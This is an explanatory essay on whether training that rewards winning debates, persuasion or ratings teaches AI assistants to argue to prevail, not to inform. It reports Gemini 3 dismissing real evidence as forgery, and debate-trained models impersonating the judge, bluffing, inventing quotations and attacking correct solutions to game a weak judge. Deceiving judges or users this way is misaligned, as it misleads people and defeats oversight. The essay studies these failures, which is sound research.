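# Training Objectives That Reward Winning Arguments, and Their Effect on How AI Assistants Disagree

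## Three ways training can reward winning an argument

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini are language models, which are programs that generate text. Their developers first train them to continue text from the web, then train them further with rewards, which are numbers that score what the model writes. Some training methods give a higher score to a model that wins an argument, which can mean beating an opponent in a debate, changing a listener's mind or writing the answer a reader prefers. It is an open question whether a model trained this way develops habits of arguing to win and carries them into conversations where a person only wants to know something.

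Google's Gemini 3 provided a small example of this behaviour in November 2025. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model a day before its release and could not get it to accept that the year was 2025. By his own account, reprinted in the blog post *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, he kept supplying articles and images from that year, and the replies dismissed them as fakes. They accused him of using generative AI to fool the model and described supposed signs that real Wikipedia entries were forged. He then noticed that he had left the search tool off. With search on, the model looked things up and conceded.

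Outdated information explains the model's first wrong reply. Without search, a model has only its training data to go on, and Karpathy suspected that his version also had a stale system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation). This explains the hunt for giveaways less well, though a model that puts a high enough probability on its being 2024 will treat any page dated 2025 as suspicious. Alice Blair, a newsletter writer quoted in the same post, guessed that the model had been trained on tests so much that it takes ordinary requests for tests too. Neither guess involves a reward for winning arguments, but such rewards exist and could produce the same behaviour more directly.

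### How a reward changes a language model

After its first training on web text, a model does not yet answer questions properly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave one such model, Llama 3.1 405B, the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a plant convention, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3, a model of the same size with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. The further training usually begins with examples of questions and good answers, which the model learns to imitate before rewards are introduced.

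In reinforcement learning, the usual method for training on rewards, the model being trained is called the *policy*. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action in a given situation. For a chat model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole reply. The policy writes several replies to a prompt, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make replies like the high scorers more probable and replies like the low scorers less probable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's training similarly, with several weighted reward signals. The *judge* is the person or model whose verdict becomes the reward.

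In this loop, the policy receives only a score for each reply, without a correct reply to compare it to or an explanation of the score. If a reply scored well partly because it was accurate and partly because it sounded confident, training reinforces both features. Training can distinguish the two only by scoring other replies that have one feature but not the other.

People cannot score all the replies that such a loop produces, so developers often train a stand-in. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, which is a *preference rating*. A second model, the *reward model*, then learns to give each answer a score r that would account for the raters' choices. The standard formula linking the two is

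P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that leads by one point is preferred about 73 per cent of the time. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training became the template for later models, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

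A policy that chases the reward model's score without limit can drift a long way from sensible text. Training therefore maximises the score minus a penalty:

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. A second method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), has the same goal but doesn't need a separate reward model. It trains directly on the pairs, making the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities compared to the starting model's. The pairs need not come from people, and researchers have used a variant of DPO to train debaters on a judge model's verdicts.

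Scores also have errors, and a model in training can raise its reward by exploiting them instead of doing what the designers meant the score to measure. This is called *reward hacking*. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) name three behaviours that tend to earn undeserved reward: bragging, misleading the user, and *sycophancy*, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Since these include both bluffing and giving in, there is no reason to expect, before examining a particular reward, that all its errors will favour stubbornness.

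### Debate wins, changed beliefs and ratings

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed *debate training* in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to oversee systems whose answers they could not check unaided. Two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the three treat as an empirical question for each setting. Later work replaced the human judge with a model. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) have one debater defend the right answer to a reading question and the other defend a tempting wrong one. The reward for each speech is the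 judge's expected final confidence in the speaker's side. They also trained models in *consultancy*, where one model argues for an assigned answer before a judge and no opponent replies. Kenton and colleagues have one player, Alice, solve a mathematics problem and another, Bob, criticise her solution. A weaker model judges eight times, and if six of the eight votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

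A *persuasion reward* involves no opponent and measures how much the listener's belief changes. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, define persuasive success as μ_T − μ_0, the listener's final belief in the model's position minus the initial belief. The model they train plays a prosecutor in real criminal cases from London's Old Bailey, using a fixed list of evidence for each case. Another model plays the juror and reports a probability of conviction after each of three messages. A stubborn juror starts at 0.1, so a prosecutor who brings that juror to 0.7 earns 0.6, plus a small bonus for correct format. The prosecutor seeks a conviction in every case, whatever the defendant did. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a variant that gives a reward at every turn, computed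 from the listener model's internal probabilities. A prosecutor can also earn the reward by moving the juror with a false claim. "Reward hacking" is an awkward name for this danger, because the formula includes only the change in belief and has measured it correctly.

Preference ratings reward winning arguments only indirectly. A rater picks the better of two answers, which need not be part of a dispute. But if raters favour confident prose, a model can score higher by sounding certain, and if they favour answers that share their views, it can score higher by agreeing. In April 2025 OpenAI added a related reward signal, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to individual ChatGPT replies instead of comparing two. The company later wrote that such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

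The three differ most in how they affect *concession*, which means saying that the other party is right in whole or in part. Irving and colleagues give an example about holidays. Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, and Alice switches to Hawaii instead of finding a flaw in Bali. They argue that she should lose because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. They acknowledge that this would be unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they talk. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, one version of Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, yet his reward was still one minus Alice's. If the judge never erred, honestly confirming a correct solution would not lower Bob's reward, since he would lose anyway. Because the judge can err, Bob may gain by disputing a correct solution.

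The table shows what follows from the reward rules alone, before any experiment. It has separate rows for ratings by outsiders and ratings by users.

| Reward | Whom the model contradicts | Who judges | Can conceding pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate win | The opposing model | A third party, human or model | On a side point, if it makes the rest more credible; on the main point, no |
| Persuasion reward | The listener | The same listener, through the change in belief | On a side point, if belief still moves the right way; on the main point, no |
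| Preference rating by an outside reader | The user in the conversation | The reader who compares two answers | Yes, if the reader prefers the answer that concedes |
| Rating by the user | The user | The same user | Yes, even when the user is wrong |

The column for the judge matters more than it may seem to. A third party judges a debate, so a debater can win without convincing the opponent. In chat, the person who rates a reply is often the person it contradicts. If Karpathy's rating had supplied the reward, Gemini's accusations of forgery would presumably have scored badly. A model in that position can score well by convincing the user or, more easily, by agreeing. A habit that wins debates might therefore lose ratings, and training on users' ratings might reduce stubbornness that another reward had produced. The judge for the persuasion reward is the person being argued with, as is often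 the case in chat, but the formula gives no credit for leaving that person's belief unchanged, however sound the belief.

### From the reward to everyday conversation

The worry about all this has the form of an argument with four premises.

1. Some training objectives reward a model for prevailing whether or not it is right.
2. Training on those objectives teaches contest habits, such as refusing to concede or defending a claim after the evidence has turned against it.
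3. Those habits appear in conversations where nobody set a contest.
4. Deployed assistants have had enough training of this kind, and later training has not undone it, for the effect to matter.

Therefore, when AI assistants contradict people in everyday use, their responses sometimes depend on what will win the argument, when they should depend on what is accurate. This does not imply that the model wants or plans to win.

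One can check the first premise largely by reading how the reward is defined. Neither the persuasion reward nor the debate reward includes a term for truth, and Kenton and colleagues deliberately kept the correct answers out of debate training. In debate, however, the judge is supposed to reward truth, and a defender of debate can reply that the truthful side wins often enough. How far the premise holds for debate therefore depends on how good the judge is, while for ratings it depends on whether raters check what they read.

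A reward that favours a bad habit does not necessarily teach it. The policy has to produce the behaviour now and then before training can strengthen it, and honest argument may score just as well. The model may also have had the habit before this training, since the web is full of people who will not back down. Evidence for the second premise therefore has to compare the same model before and after training.

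The third premise concerns *spillover*, the appearance of a behaviour learned under one training objective in situations that the objective did not cover. Spillover is possible because the same model usually operates in both settings. In the mathematics debates, a single policy plays both Alice and Bob, so training on Bob's attacks alters the same parameters that write Alice's solutions. Irving and colleagues, who invented debate training, also planned for the agents to be used outside debates, noting that after training they can simply state their answers. Still, a prompt that announces a debate differs from a question about the date, and a model could learn to argue combatively only when it sees the announcement. General experience with reward training gives some support to both possibilities. Lambert writes that RLHF carries over to new domains far better than imitation of examples does.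 He also writes that reinforcement learning can make narrow changes, and cites Tülu 3, which kept its broad abilities after reinforcement learning on mathematics prompts alone. However, the preservation of a model's abilities is weak evidence that its manner would also stay the same.

As for the fourth premise, companies' use of preference training to build assistants is well documented, while the debate and persuasion runs described here are research experiments. Companies may be starting to use similar training in their products, since Wei and colleagues write that developers now train frontier models for tasks such as negotiation, which call for persuasion. According to Lambert, leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude now go through many successive rounds of training, and the developers of the most complex models have not released the full details. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how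 much of a given assistant's training rewarded winning arguments, or whether a later round, perhaps one that rewarded admitting mistakes, removed the habit.

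## Disagreeing to inform and disagreeing to prevail

Suppose a woman asks an assistant about a damp cellar wall. She suspects that steam from her tumble dryer is condensing on it. The assistant replies that groundwater is coming through the wall, which would mean an expensive repair. She tapes a sheet of foil to the wall. Two days later, she reports that the foil is wet on the side facing the room and dry on the side facing the wall, which is good evidence of condensation.

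If the assistant now tells her that she was probably right, its behavior fits *disagreeing to inform*, which means contradicting a user to give them a more accurate view, and stopping when shown to be wrong. If it insists that she taped the foil badly, it may be *disagreeing to prevail*, which means contradicting a user in whatever way helps the model's position win, accurate or not. People do sometimes tape foil badly, though, and a single reply is rarely enough to tell which kind of disagreement it is.

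### What the contradiction responds to

"So that" and "governed by" sound like descriptions of motives, but one can read both definitions as claims about what makes a reply change. One can test such claims without knowing any motives, just as burning toast near a smoke alarm can show that it responds to particles in the air.

For a model, the equivalent is to run two versions of a conversation that differ only in which side of the foil the woman finds wet. A model that disagrees to inform drops its groundwater explanation when the room side is wet and keeps it when the wall side is wet. If it claims the foil supports it in both versions, or criticizes the test only when the result goes against groundwater, the evidence has little influence on what it says.

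Another pair of conversations has the same evidence but differs in which arguments would persuade the listener. In one, the woman mentions that she is a surveyor, and in the other she says she has no idea how the foil test works. Giving the novice a simpler explanation is ordinary tact. But if the model concedes to the surveyor and tells the novice that the foil proves nothing, its verdict depends on whether the listener can catch the mistake.

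Experimenters need both comparisons because the claim with better evidence usually also wins the argument. With a listener who understands the test, denying a clear result tends to lose, so even a model that aims only to win might concede. The two kinds of disagreement lead to different replies when a false claim could win. This is easier to test cleanly with models than with people, since the same model can start both conversations in the same state. Its replies vary by chance, so experimenters have to compare how often it concedes over many runs, and the answer will often be a matter of degree.

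### Plato's eristics and Walton's dialogues

Greek philosophers made a similar distinction between *eristic* argument, which aims at victory (*eris* means strife), and *dialectic*, which looks for the truth through question and answer. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates defines shape and then imagines how he would answer an objector. He would tell an eristic objector that he has given his answer and that it is the objector's job to refute it. He would answer a friend more mildly, still speaking the truth but also arguing from premises the friend was willing to accept.

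*Dialectic And Eristic* (2014), a conference paper on the history of the two terms, quotes passages that come closer to a behavioural test. The *Euthydemus* describes two brothers who can refute any argument "as readily if it be true as if it be false". In the *Theaetetus*, the disputer trips up his opponent as often as he likes, while the dialectician corrects him only when necessary and explains the error. The paper warns against identifying eristic by how often someone refutes others, since Socrates does so often and an eristic arguer may do so only occasionally. It also cites the historian Theodor Gomperz's remark that nobody ever called himself an eristic. People used the word to insult others, and a user who has just lost an argument with an assistant may be similarly quick to call it stubborn.

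In *Informal Logic*, the philosopher Douglas Walton sorts conversations by their purpose. The same remark can be proper in one type and out of place in another.

| Type of dialogue | Starts from | Each participant tries to |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A conflict of opinions | Persuade the other |
| Inquiry | A need for proof | Find and verify evidence |
| Information-seeking | A need for information | Acquire or give information |
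| Deliberation | A practical choice | Coordinate goals and actions |
| Negotiation | A conflict of interests | Get what they most want |
| Eristic, including the quarrel | A personal conflict | Hit out at the opponent |

The woman with the damp wall began an information-seeking dialogue, which includes consulting an expert as a subtype (Walton and Macagno, 2007, *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity*). Once she disagrees, the conversation may reasonably turn into an inquiry or a persuasion dialogue. Persuasion in Walton's sense requires each side to argue from what the other accepts and to answer the other's questions helpfully and honestly. The persuasion reward in the Old Bailey experiments imposes no such requirements. Formal debate has judges and rules, but Walton notes that the rules often permit fallacies and personal attacks, and that an argument can succeed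 without being reasonable.

Misunderstandings arise when one type of dialogue changes into another unnoticed. For Walton and Macagno, a shift is licit if it serves the original conversation or if both parties agree to it. In one of their examples, a homeowner and a builder are bargaining over the depth of foundations when the owner stops to ask about building standards and earthquake risk. Once the owner has the answers, they can go back to bargaining. A shift is illicit if one party's own purpose overrides the shared one. An assistant makes an illicit shift if someone asks it for information and it defends its first answer as a lawyer would. Gemini moved from disputing the date to accusing Karpathy, who had supplied it, of dishonesty, and whatever caused this, it is typical of a quarrel. Walton defines dialogue types by people's goals, however, so with a model one has to identify them from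 its moves.

### Arguing to win and arguing to learn

Psychologists have produced both styles of argument by instruction. *The influence of social interaction on intuitions of objectivity and subjectivity* (Fisher, Knobe and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes *arguing to learn*, in which each person tries to reach a more accurate answer, from *arguing to win*, in which each tries to beat the other and has no interest in changing their own view. The researchers paired people from an online work platform who disagreed on at least three controversial topics, such as abortion or the legalisation of marijuana. Each pair discussed three topics in a private chat room, for four minutes each. Some pairs read that the exchange was highly competitive and that "your task will be to outperform the other person". The others read that it was highly cooperative and that they should learn as much as they could.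 After each topic, the 130 participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that "at least one side must be wrong".

The instructions changed how people behaved. Independent raters scored the transcripts on a scale that combined argumentativeness, lack of expressed agreement and contradiction without evidence, and the competitive exchanges scored higher (4.22 against 3.41). The competitive group also agreed more that one side must be wrong, averaging 4.24 against 3.39. Cooperation seems to have lowered these ratings rather than competition raising them, since another 100 people who rated the topics without discussing them averaged 4.44, about the same as the competitive group.

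In later experiments, people wrote essays for a discussion that never took place. The gap remained (4.76 against 4.33), although the two groups did not differ in their positions or confidence. It also remained when the question was reworded to ask directly whether there was an objectively true answer, and when participants were promised anonymity.

None of these experiments measured whether anyone became more accurate or gave way to a good argument. Believing that a question has a single right answer is also not a sign of arguing to win. If two people disagree about what year it is, at least one of them is wrong, and a person who argues to learn should say so. Felton and Crowell report more direct evidence on accuracy from earlier studies of adolescents and young adults, which suggest that people learn more from argument that seeks consensus than from argument that seeks to persuade. Fisher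 and colleagues add that arguing to win can be useful because determined opponents can expose the weak points of a position. For research on models, the most useful result from Fisher and colleagues may be that a few lines of instruction changed how people argued. A model's combative reply could likewise come from the wording of its prompt, so a comparison between two models must use the same prompt.

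### Five marks, and how each can mislead

When researchers cannot run paired conversations, they have to rely on signs in the replies. The most direct sign is that the model concedes when given a good reason. But a model that agrees with everyone would also concede, so this is weak evidence unless the same model keeps its answer when the woman merely says she is sure it is the dryer. Researchers therefore separate *rational updating*, changing an answer because the user supplied a good reason, from *unsupported yielding*, changing it because the user objected without evidence. A concession on a side point can also be tactical. A refusal to concede may mean that the model did not understand the reason or, as may happen with critics trained to win debates, that its training did not reward conceding.

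Stated confidence should also match accuracy. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, about 80 per cent of the claims it makes with 80 per cent confidence are true. *The Illusion of Argument Justification* (Fisher and Keil, 2013) reports that people are not well calibrated about how well they can justify a position. A model can have a similar fault even if it is well calibrated on average. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers at 95 per cent confidence. Users accept 900 of them, of which 873 are right, and dispute the other 100, of which 77 are right. The model is perfectly calibrated overall, with 950 correct answers, but it is far too confident in the disputed ones. Calibration also doesn't measure what the model left out.

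An assistant arguing that groundwater causes the damp might volunteer that damp appearing mainly on laundry days would fit the woman's theory. Volunteering evidence for the other side is an unreliable sign of an intent to inform, because an advocate may raise a weak objection in order to refute it. An evenly balanced list also misinforms when nearly all the evidence points one way. In the first essay experiment by Fisher and colleagues, balance did not distinguish people assigned to prepare to win from those assigned to prepare to learn. Raters gave their essays similar scores for balance (3.07 and 3.10 out of 7, respectively).

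The points an assistant chooses to dispute can also suggest whether it is trying to inform or to prevail. Someone informing the woman would focus on the facts that determine whether she should vent the dryer or dig up the garden, and wouldn't correct her for using the wrong word for mould. Contradicting her on points that don't affect her decision looks more like point-scoring. But a skilled persuader also focuses on the points that decide a choice, because those are the ones worth winning. The assistant also may not know what the decision is, and a distinction that seems pedantic could matter to someone filling in an insurance claim.

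After a refutation, an arguer may shift ground without admitting the loss, as Alice does when she answers Bali with Hawaii in the example by Irving and colleagues. This is sometimes fair, because a claim can rest on several reasons, but losing one of them should reduce confidence. Suppose two independent reasons each multiply the odds of groundwater by four. Together they raise even odds to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. If one reason is refuted, the odds fall to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. A model that then relies on the other reason has revised its view only if it also lowers its estimate to 80 per cent.

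Holding on has some merit even then. *Dialectic And Eristic* cites Schopenhauer's observation that people resist an argument that seems sound in the hope that a reply will occur to them later. It also mentions criminal cases that were reopened because someone resisted the evidence of guilt and eventually found new evidence. But a person can keep looking for a reply while admitting that the other side has the better case for now.

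### Hard cases

Tone is easy to notice but is a poor guide to whether a model is disagreeing to inform or to prevail. "No, the water is coming from outside" is blunt, but it informs the woman if it is right and the model would have changed its answer after a contrary foil result. A warmer reply might thank her for her careful test, call her theory understandable and leave out a fact that supports it. To count this as disagreeing to prevail, one has to show that the model had the fact available, for example by asking it in a fresh conversation for the considerations on both sides. If it mentions the laundry-day pattern there but drops it when defending groundwater, the omission depends on which side the model is defending.

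Counting how often an assistant contradicts users is also a poor way to tell whether it disagrees to inform or to prevail. If 30 users in 100 have a false belief, an assistant that informs them should contradict about 30, and fewer if the users are better informed. Two assistants could also each contradict 20 users in 100, with one contradicting only users who are wrong and the other choosing users at random.

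Suppose next that the woman asks the assistant to play devil's advocate and argue as hard as it can against her view. Its arguments now depend on what would defeat her position, so it technically meets the definition of disagreeing to prevail. That seems fine, since she asked for it, knows the case is one-sided and can use it to test her view before she spends any money. In Walton and Macagno's terms, both parties agreed to the shift. Invented evidence would still mislead her. Most importantly, if the assistant keeps up the advocacy when she asks for its honest estimate, she no longer has the arrangement she agreed to.

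When a model wins the point and is correct, you may not be able to tell from the transcript alone whether it was disagreeing to inform or to prevail. If groundwater really is coming in, a model that would have defended that explanation against any evidence gives the same answer as one that followed the evidence. The user is no worse off this time, but the difference appears in conversations where the model is wrong.

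A model may also be both stubborn and sincerely wrong, meaning that it gives the same false answer whether or not anyone disputes it. Gemini without its search tool may have been such a case. Such a model is not disagreeing to inform, because it does not stop when shown to be wrong, but it need not be disagreeing to prevail either, since it may simply weigh evidence badly. One test is to present the foil result as part of a stranger's problem, before the model has taken a position. If the model misreads the result there too, it has misunderstood the evidence. If it reads the result correctly there and rejects it only when defending its own answer, its reply depends on the position it has taken. However, a tendency to stay consistent with text already in the conversation could produce this pattern without any training on winning.

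### How human debaters persuade themselves

People can come to sincerely believe a position because they had to argue for it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare after learning the motion, and just before speaking they estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the EU, one statement was that more than 35 per cent of UK citizens in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. More accurate estimates gave debaters a better chance of a cash prize, so they had a reason to report what they believed.

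The two sides held the same beliefs on average before they knew the motions. After preparation, each side gave more credence to the facts that suited it, and the two differed by about 7 percentage points. They also differed by about 6 points on how likely the proposition was to win most of the debates in other rooms. After an hour of debate, they still differed by about 5 points on the facts, although debaters at the online competitions could now list more arguments for the opposing side. At those competitions, about 80 per cent of the post-debate gap on the facts remained the next day, and raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect. These shifts are modest, averaging about a fifth of those in earlier laboratory studies. More experienced debaters shifted about half as much on the facts, but no less on how strong they thought their side was.

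Self-persuasion may help people win. *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), a blog post by two of the three economists, describes an experiment in which people who learned that they could earn money by persuading others became more confident about their performance on an intellectual test, and this confidence made them more persuasive. At the debating competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned side scored higher.

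The human findings are only an analogy for models, and they don't establish that a model rewarded for winning will come to believe whatever it argues. The debaters' beliefs shifted within minutes after they learned their side, before any judge had scored them, and the shift lasted overnight. A model with fixed parameters ordinarily carries nothing from one conversation to the next. Training does change the parameters, but over many debates, and if those debates assign sides at random, training has no single position to favour. It could more plausibly teach a general habit, such as overstating whatever the model is defending. The human experiments also used bets to measure private beliefs, whereas a model's stated probability is an output that the same training can alter.

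The closest parallel may lie within a single conversation. Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of the effect to debaters putting more work into arguments for their own side. Similarly, a model that has just written several arguments for groundwater is continuing from a one-sided text, which might affect its next estimate. To test this, researchers could have a model argue an assigned side, then ask it for a probability both in the same conversation and in a fresh one. A shift only in the same conversation would suggest that the text it had just written was the cause. A shift that appeared in fresh conversations only after debate training would more likely come from the training.

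## Rewarding debate wins

Debate training rewards a model for winning, so it is an obvious place to check whether training can teach a model to overstate the position it defends. Several groups have trained models this way, and some studied the transcripts as well as the scores. The model that proposed answers mostly improved, while the model that criticised them learned to object whether or not it had good grounds.

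### Why a lie should be harder to defend

Irving, Christiano and Amodei designed the debate game for questions that a judge cannot settle alone. Suppose a model tells a shopkeeper that nothing in her 300-page supply contract lets the supplier raise prices. She has no time to read it all, but an opposing model can point her to a clause on page 212. If the first model replies that a definition on page 9 makes the clause harmless, the opponent can point her to that page too. Each step narrows the dispute until it depends on one sentence she can read. A model that lies must be able to answer any attack, because its opponent needs only one that works.

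The three supported this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve. A judge with limited time can settle problems in a class called NP by checking a single argument, and problems in PSPACE, which most researchers believe is far larger, by watching a debate between perfect players. They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which a classifier shown six pixels named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When two players competed to choose the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent.

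Real models do not play perfectly, and a real judge may be unable to check even the last step. *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja et al., 2026) points out that debate training by definition encourages models to persuade the judge, so strong debaters might find ways to exploit a weak judge. The original argument also barely covers the critic of a correct answer, which has no sound case to make and can win only if the judge makes a mistake.

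### What a concession earns

In the mathematics debates that Kenton and colleagues ran, Bob's reward is 1 − r, where r is Alice's share of the judge's votes. Suppose Bob is 90 per cent sure that Alice's solution is right. If he confirms it, the judge will nearly always side with her, and Bob might expect a reward of 0.02. If he objects and has a 20 per cent chance of winning, his expected reward is 0.20. Objecting therefore gives him ten times the expected reward, even though he thinks Alice is probably right.

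The judge need not be especially gullible for this to happen. Bob's expected reward from objecting is

P(solution right) × (his vote share if it is right) + P(solution wrong) × (his vote share if it is wrong).

If Bob is 90 per cent sure that Alice is right, and the judge accepts 13 per cent of groundless objections and 80 per cent of sound ones, Bob's chance of winning by objecting is 0.9 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 0.80, or about 0.20. His confidence hardly matters to the choice, because as long as objecting never loses him votes that conceding would have won, it is at least as good as conceding, even if he is certain that Alice is right.

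Human reviewers have a reputation to protect. Colleagues stop listening to a reviewer who attacks every paper, so honestly saying "I found nothing wrong" can help the reviewer later. Bob has no such reason to hold back, because the judge scores each debate without regard to his earlier bluffs. This scoring rule does not reward conceding, though others can.

Even a small difference in reward can change a model's behavior. In the usual procedure, as Wells and colleagues describe it, the algorithm subtracts the average reward of all the responses to a prompt from each one's reward. For example, a model might write eight critiques of one correct solution. Five concede and two object, all for zero reward, while the eighth objects and wins a quarter of the votes, for a reward of 0.25. The average is about 0.03, so the successful objection gets +0.22 and the other seven get −0.03. Training makes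 that objection more likely and the rest slightly less likely. Failed objections are penalized as much as concessions, but over many such groups only objections ever score above average, so concessions would likely become rare.

### Google DeepMind's mathematics debates

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their results in August 2026. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. On its own, the judge solved about 67 per cent of the validation problems, which the team held back from training. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The team wanted this gap because it resembles a future in which people or older models supervise more capable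 systems.

Alice and Bob each reasoned in private before writing the text that the judge and the other player could see. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. For comparison, the team trained Alice with the same judge but without Bob. Another run replaced the judge with a program that compared answers with the correct ones, to show how much the policy could learn from perfect labels.

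Without a critic, Alice learned to fool the judge, and her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She adopted an authoritative tone, declared some problems flawed and wrote passages impersonating the judge or Bob. By 30 per cent of the way through training, the impersonation appeared in about 90 per cent of cases, and by 60 per cent it appeared in almost all of them. In one late solution, to a puzzle about letters piling up in a secretary's in-tray, she gave the wrong answer and invented remarks from Bob and the judge endorsing her logic, and the real judge agreed with her. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

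This matters for the worry about contests because Alice learned to bluff without an opponent, just from having a judge she could persuade.

Adding Bob largely prevented it. At its best, the policy trained with debate solved 74.7 per cent of the validation problems, against 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent with true labels. Debate therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the other two, though its lead of two points over training without a critic is small. The team puts the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87 per cent, but warns that this figure is too high because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

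The judge's stability is more impressive. To measure it, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and TN count the right and wrong solutions that the judge classified correctly, while FP counts the wrong solutions it accepted and FN the right ones it rejected. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge who guesses has an MCC of about 0. Simple accuracy would be misleading because, if three in four of Alice's solutions were right, a judge who approved everything would also be right three times in four. The judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic, but with debate it held up much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. In fields without an answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there, so a method that stays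 near its peak is more useful than the two points suggest.

Kenton and colleagues do not fully understand why debate helped, but comparison alone does not seem to be the reason. When they removed Bob and had the judge choose between two of Alice's solutions, Alice learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge read one solution at a time. The judge apparently chose on grounds other than correctness, and no critic was there to point out the error.

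The team also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Debate helped with this judge too, and it helped more when Alice could answer Bob's critique. With that extra turn, her accuracy nearly matched her accuracy in ordinary debates under the stronger judge.

### What the critic learned

Bob, by contrast, often conceded early in training but rarely did by late training. He learned to point out steps that Alice really had skipped or failed to justify, which is useful. He also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, such as whether a question meant real or complex numbers. Quibbling seldom won him a majority of the eight votes, but it sometimes earned him one or two, which was better than none.

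Bob did this even though his default instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and called him an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth. In other runs, the instructions matched the reward and told him, if he could find no error, not to say the solution was correct but to direct the judge to the part most worth checking. Both versions ended in the same adversarial, nitpicking behaviour.

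The reward could override an instruction to deceive, as well as one to be honest, when the instruction conflicted with winning. When the team told Alice to give wrong answers and disguise them, training brought her accuracy back to roughly its usual peak, because solving the problem was an easier way to win.

Alice's accuracy gives a rough idea of how many of Bob's late objections were groundless. If about three-quarters of her answers were right, a critic who objected only to wrong answers would have confirmed about three-quarters of them. Bob rarely conceded, so he must have challenged many correct answers. This is an inference, because the team did not count concessions and based its description of their decline on a partly automated reading of the transcripts. Some of Bob's objections to correct answers may also have identified real gaps in the working.

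Two of the published transcripts show how the change affects anyone reading Bob's critiques. In one, Alice wrongly assumes that a quantity can reach a certain value, and Bob correctly identifies the mistake. In the other, she finds and checks both solutions to a logarithm problem, and Bob accuses her of contradicting herself over a special case that she handled properly. Both times, he immediately declares her wrong and announces a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from his instructions. He sounds equally sure in the two cases, so the judge cannot tell from his confidence which objection is sound. The judge works through the algebra and gets both verdicts right.

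With the handicapped judge, who was easy to sway, Bob behaved much worse. He regularly invented quotations from Alice's solution or claimed that she had misread the problem, and he put his accusations in bold and capitals. When Alice had a turn to reply, she also used bold and capitals and accused Bob in return. Even so, the judge's verdicts improved with the extra turn. Kenton and colleagues call the better verdicts a tentatively good sign, but say they would have hoped for the two players to learn something different in those later turns.

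In a separate experiment, the team rewarded Bob for correctly labelling Alice's solutions as right or wrong, and he learned to do it reasonably well. This doesn't show that, when debating, he recognised a particular solution as correct before he attacked it. His private reasoning would be a natural place to look for evidence, although a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable account of how it reached its answer.

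Even this result depended on limiting the length of critiques. In early runs with no limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. The team then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over. Peak accuracy was similar at all three limits, though at 150 words Bob was more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Short critiques also have a drawback, since a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models, debate training will probably teach the critic to exploit the judge unless designers restrict the players.

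Models trained on a judge's verdicts kept more of their reward on unseen problems than the model trained on true answers, and the difference was larger when the team cut the training set to a fifth of its size. The team's explanation is that a judge makes similar mistakes on many questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. Bluffing may therefore generalise more easily than solving equations. However, all the problems were mathematical and all the debates had the same judge, so the setting was very different from ordinary conversation.

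### A judge who got worse while the answers got better

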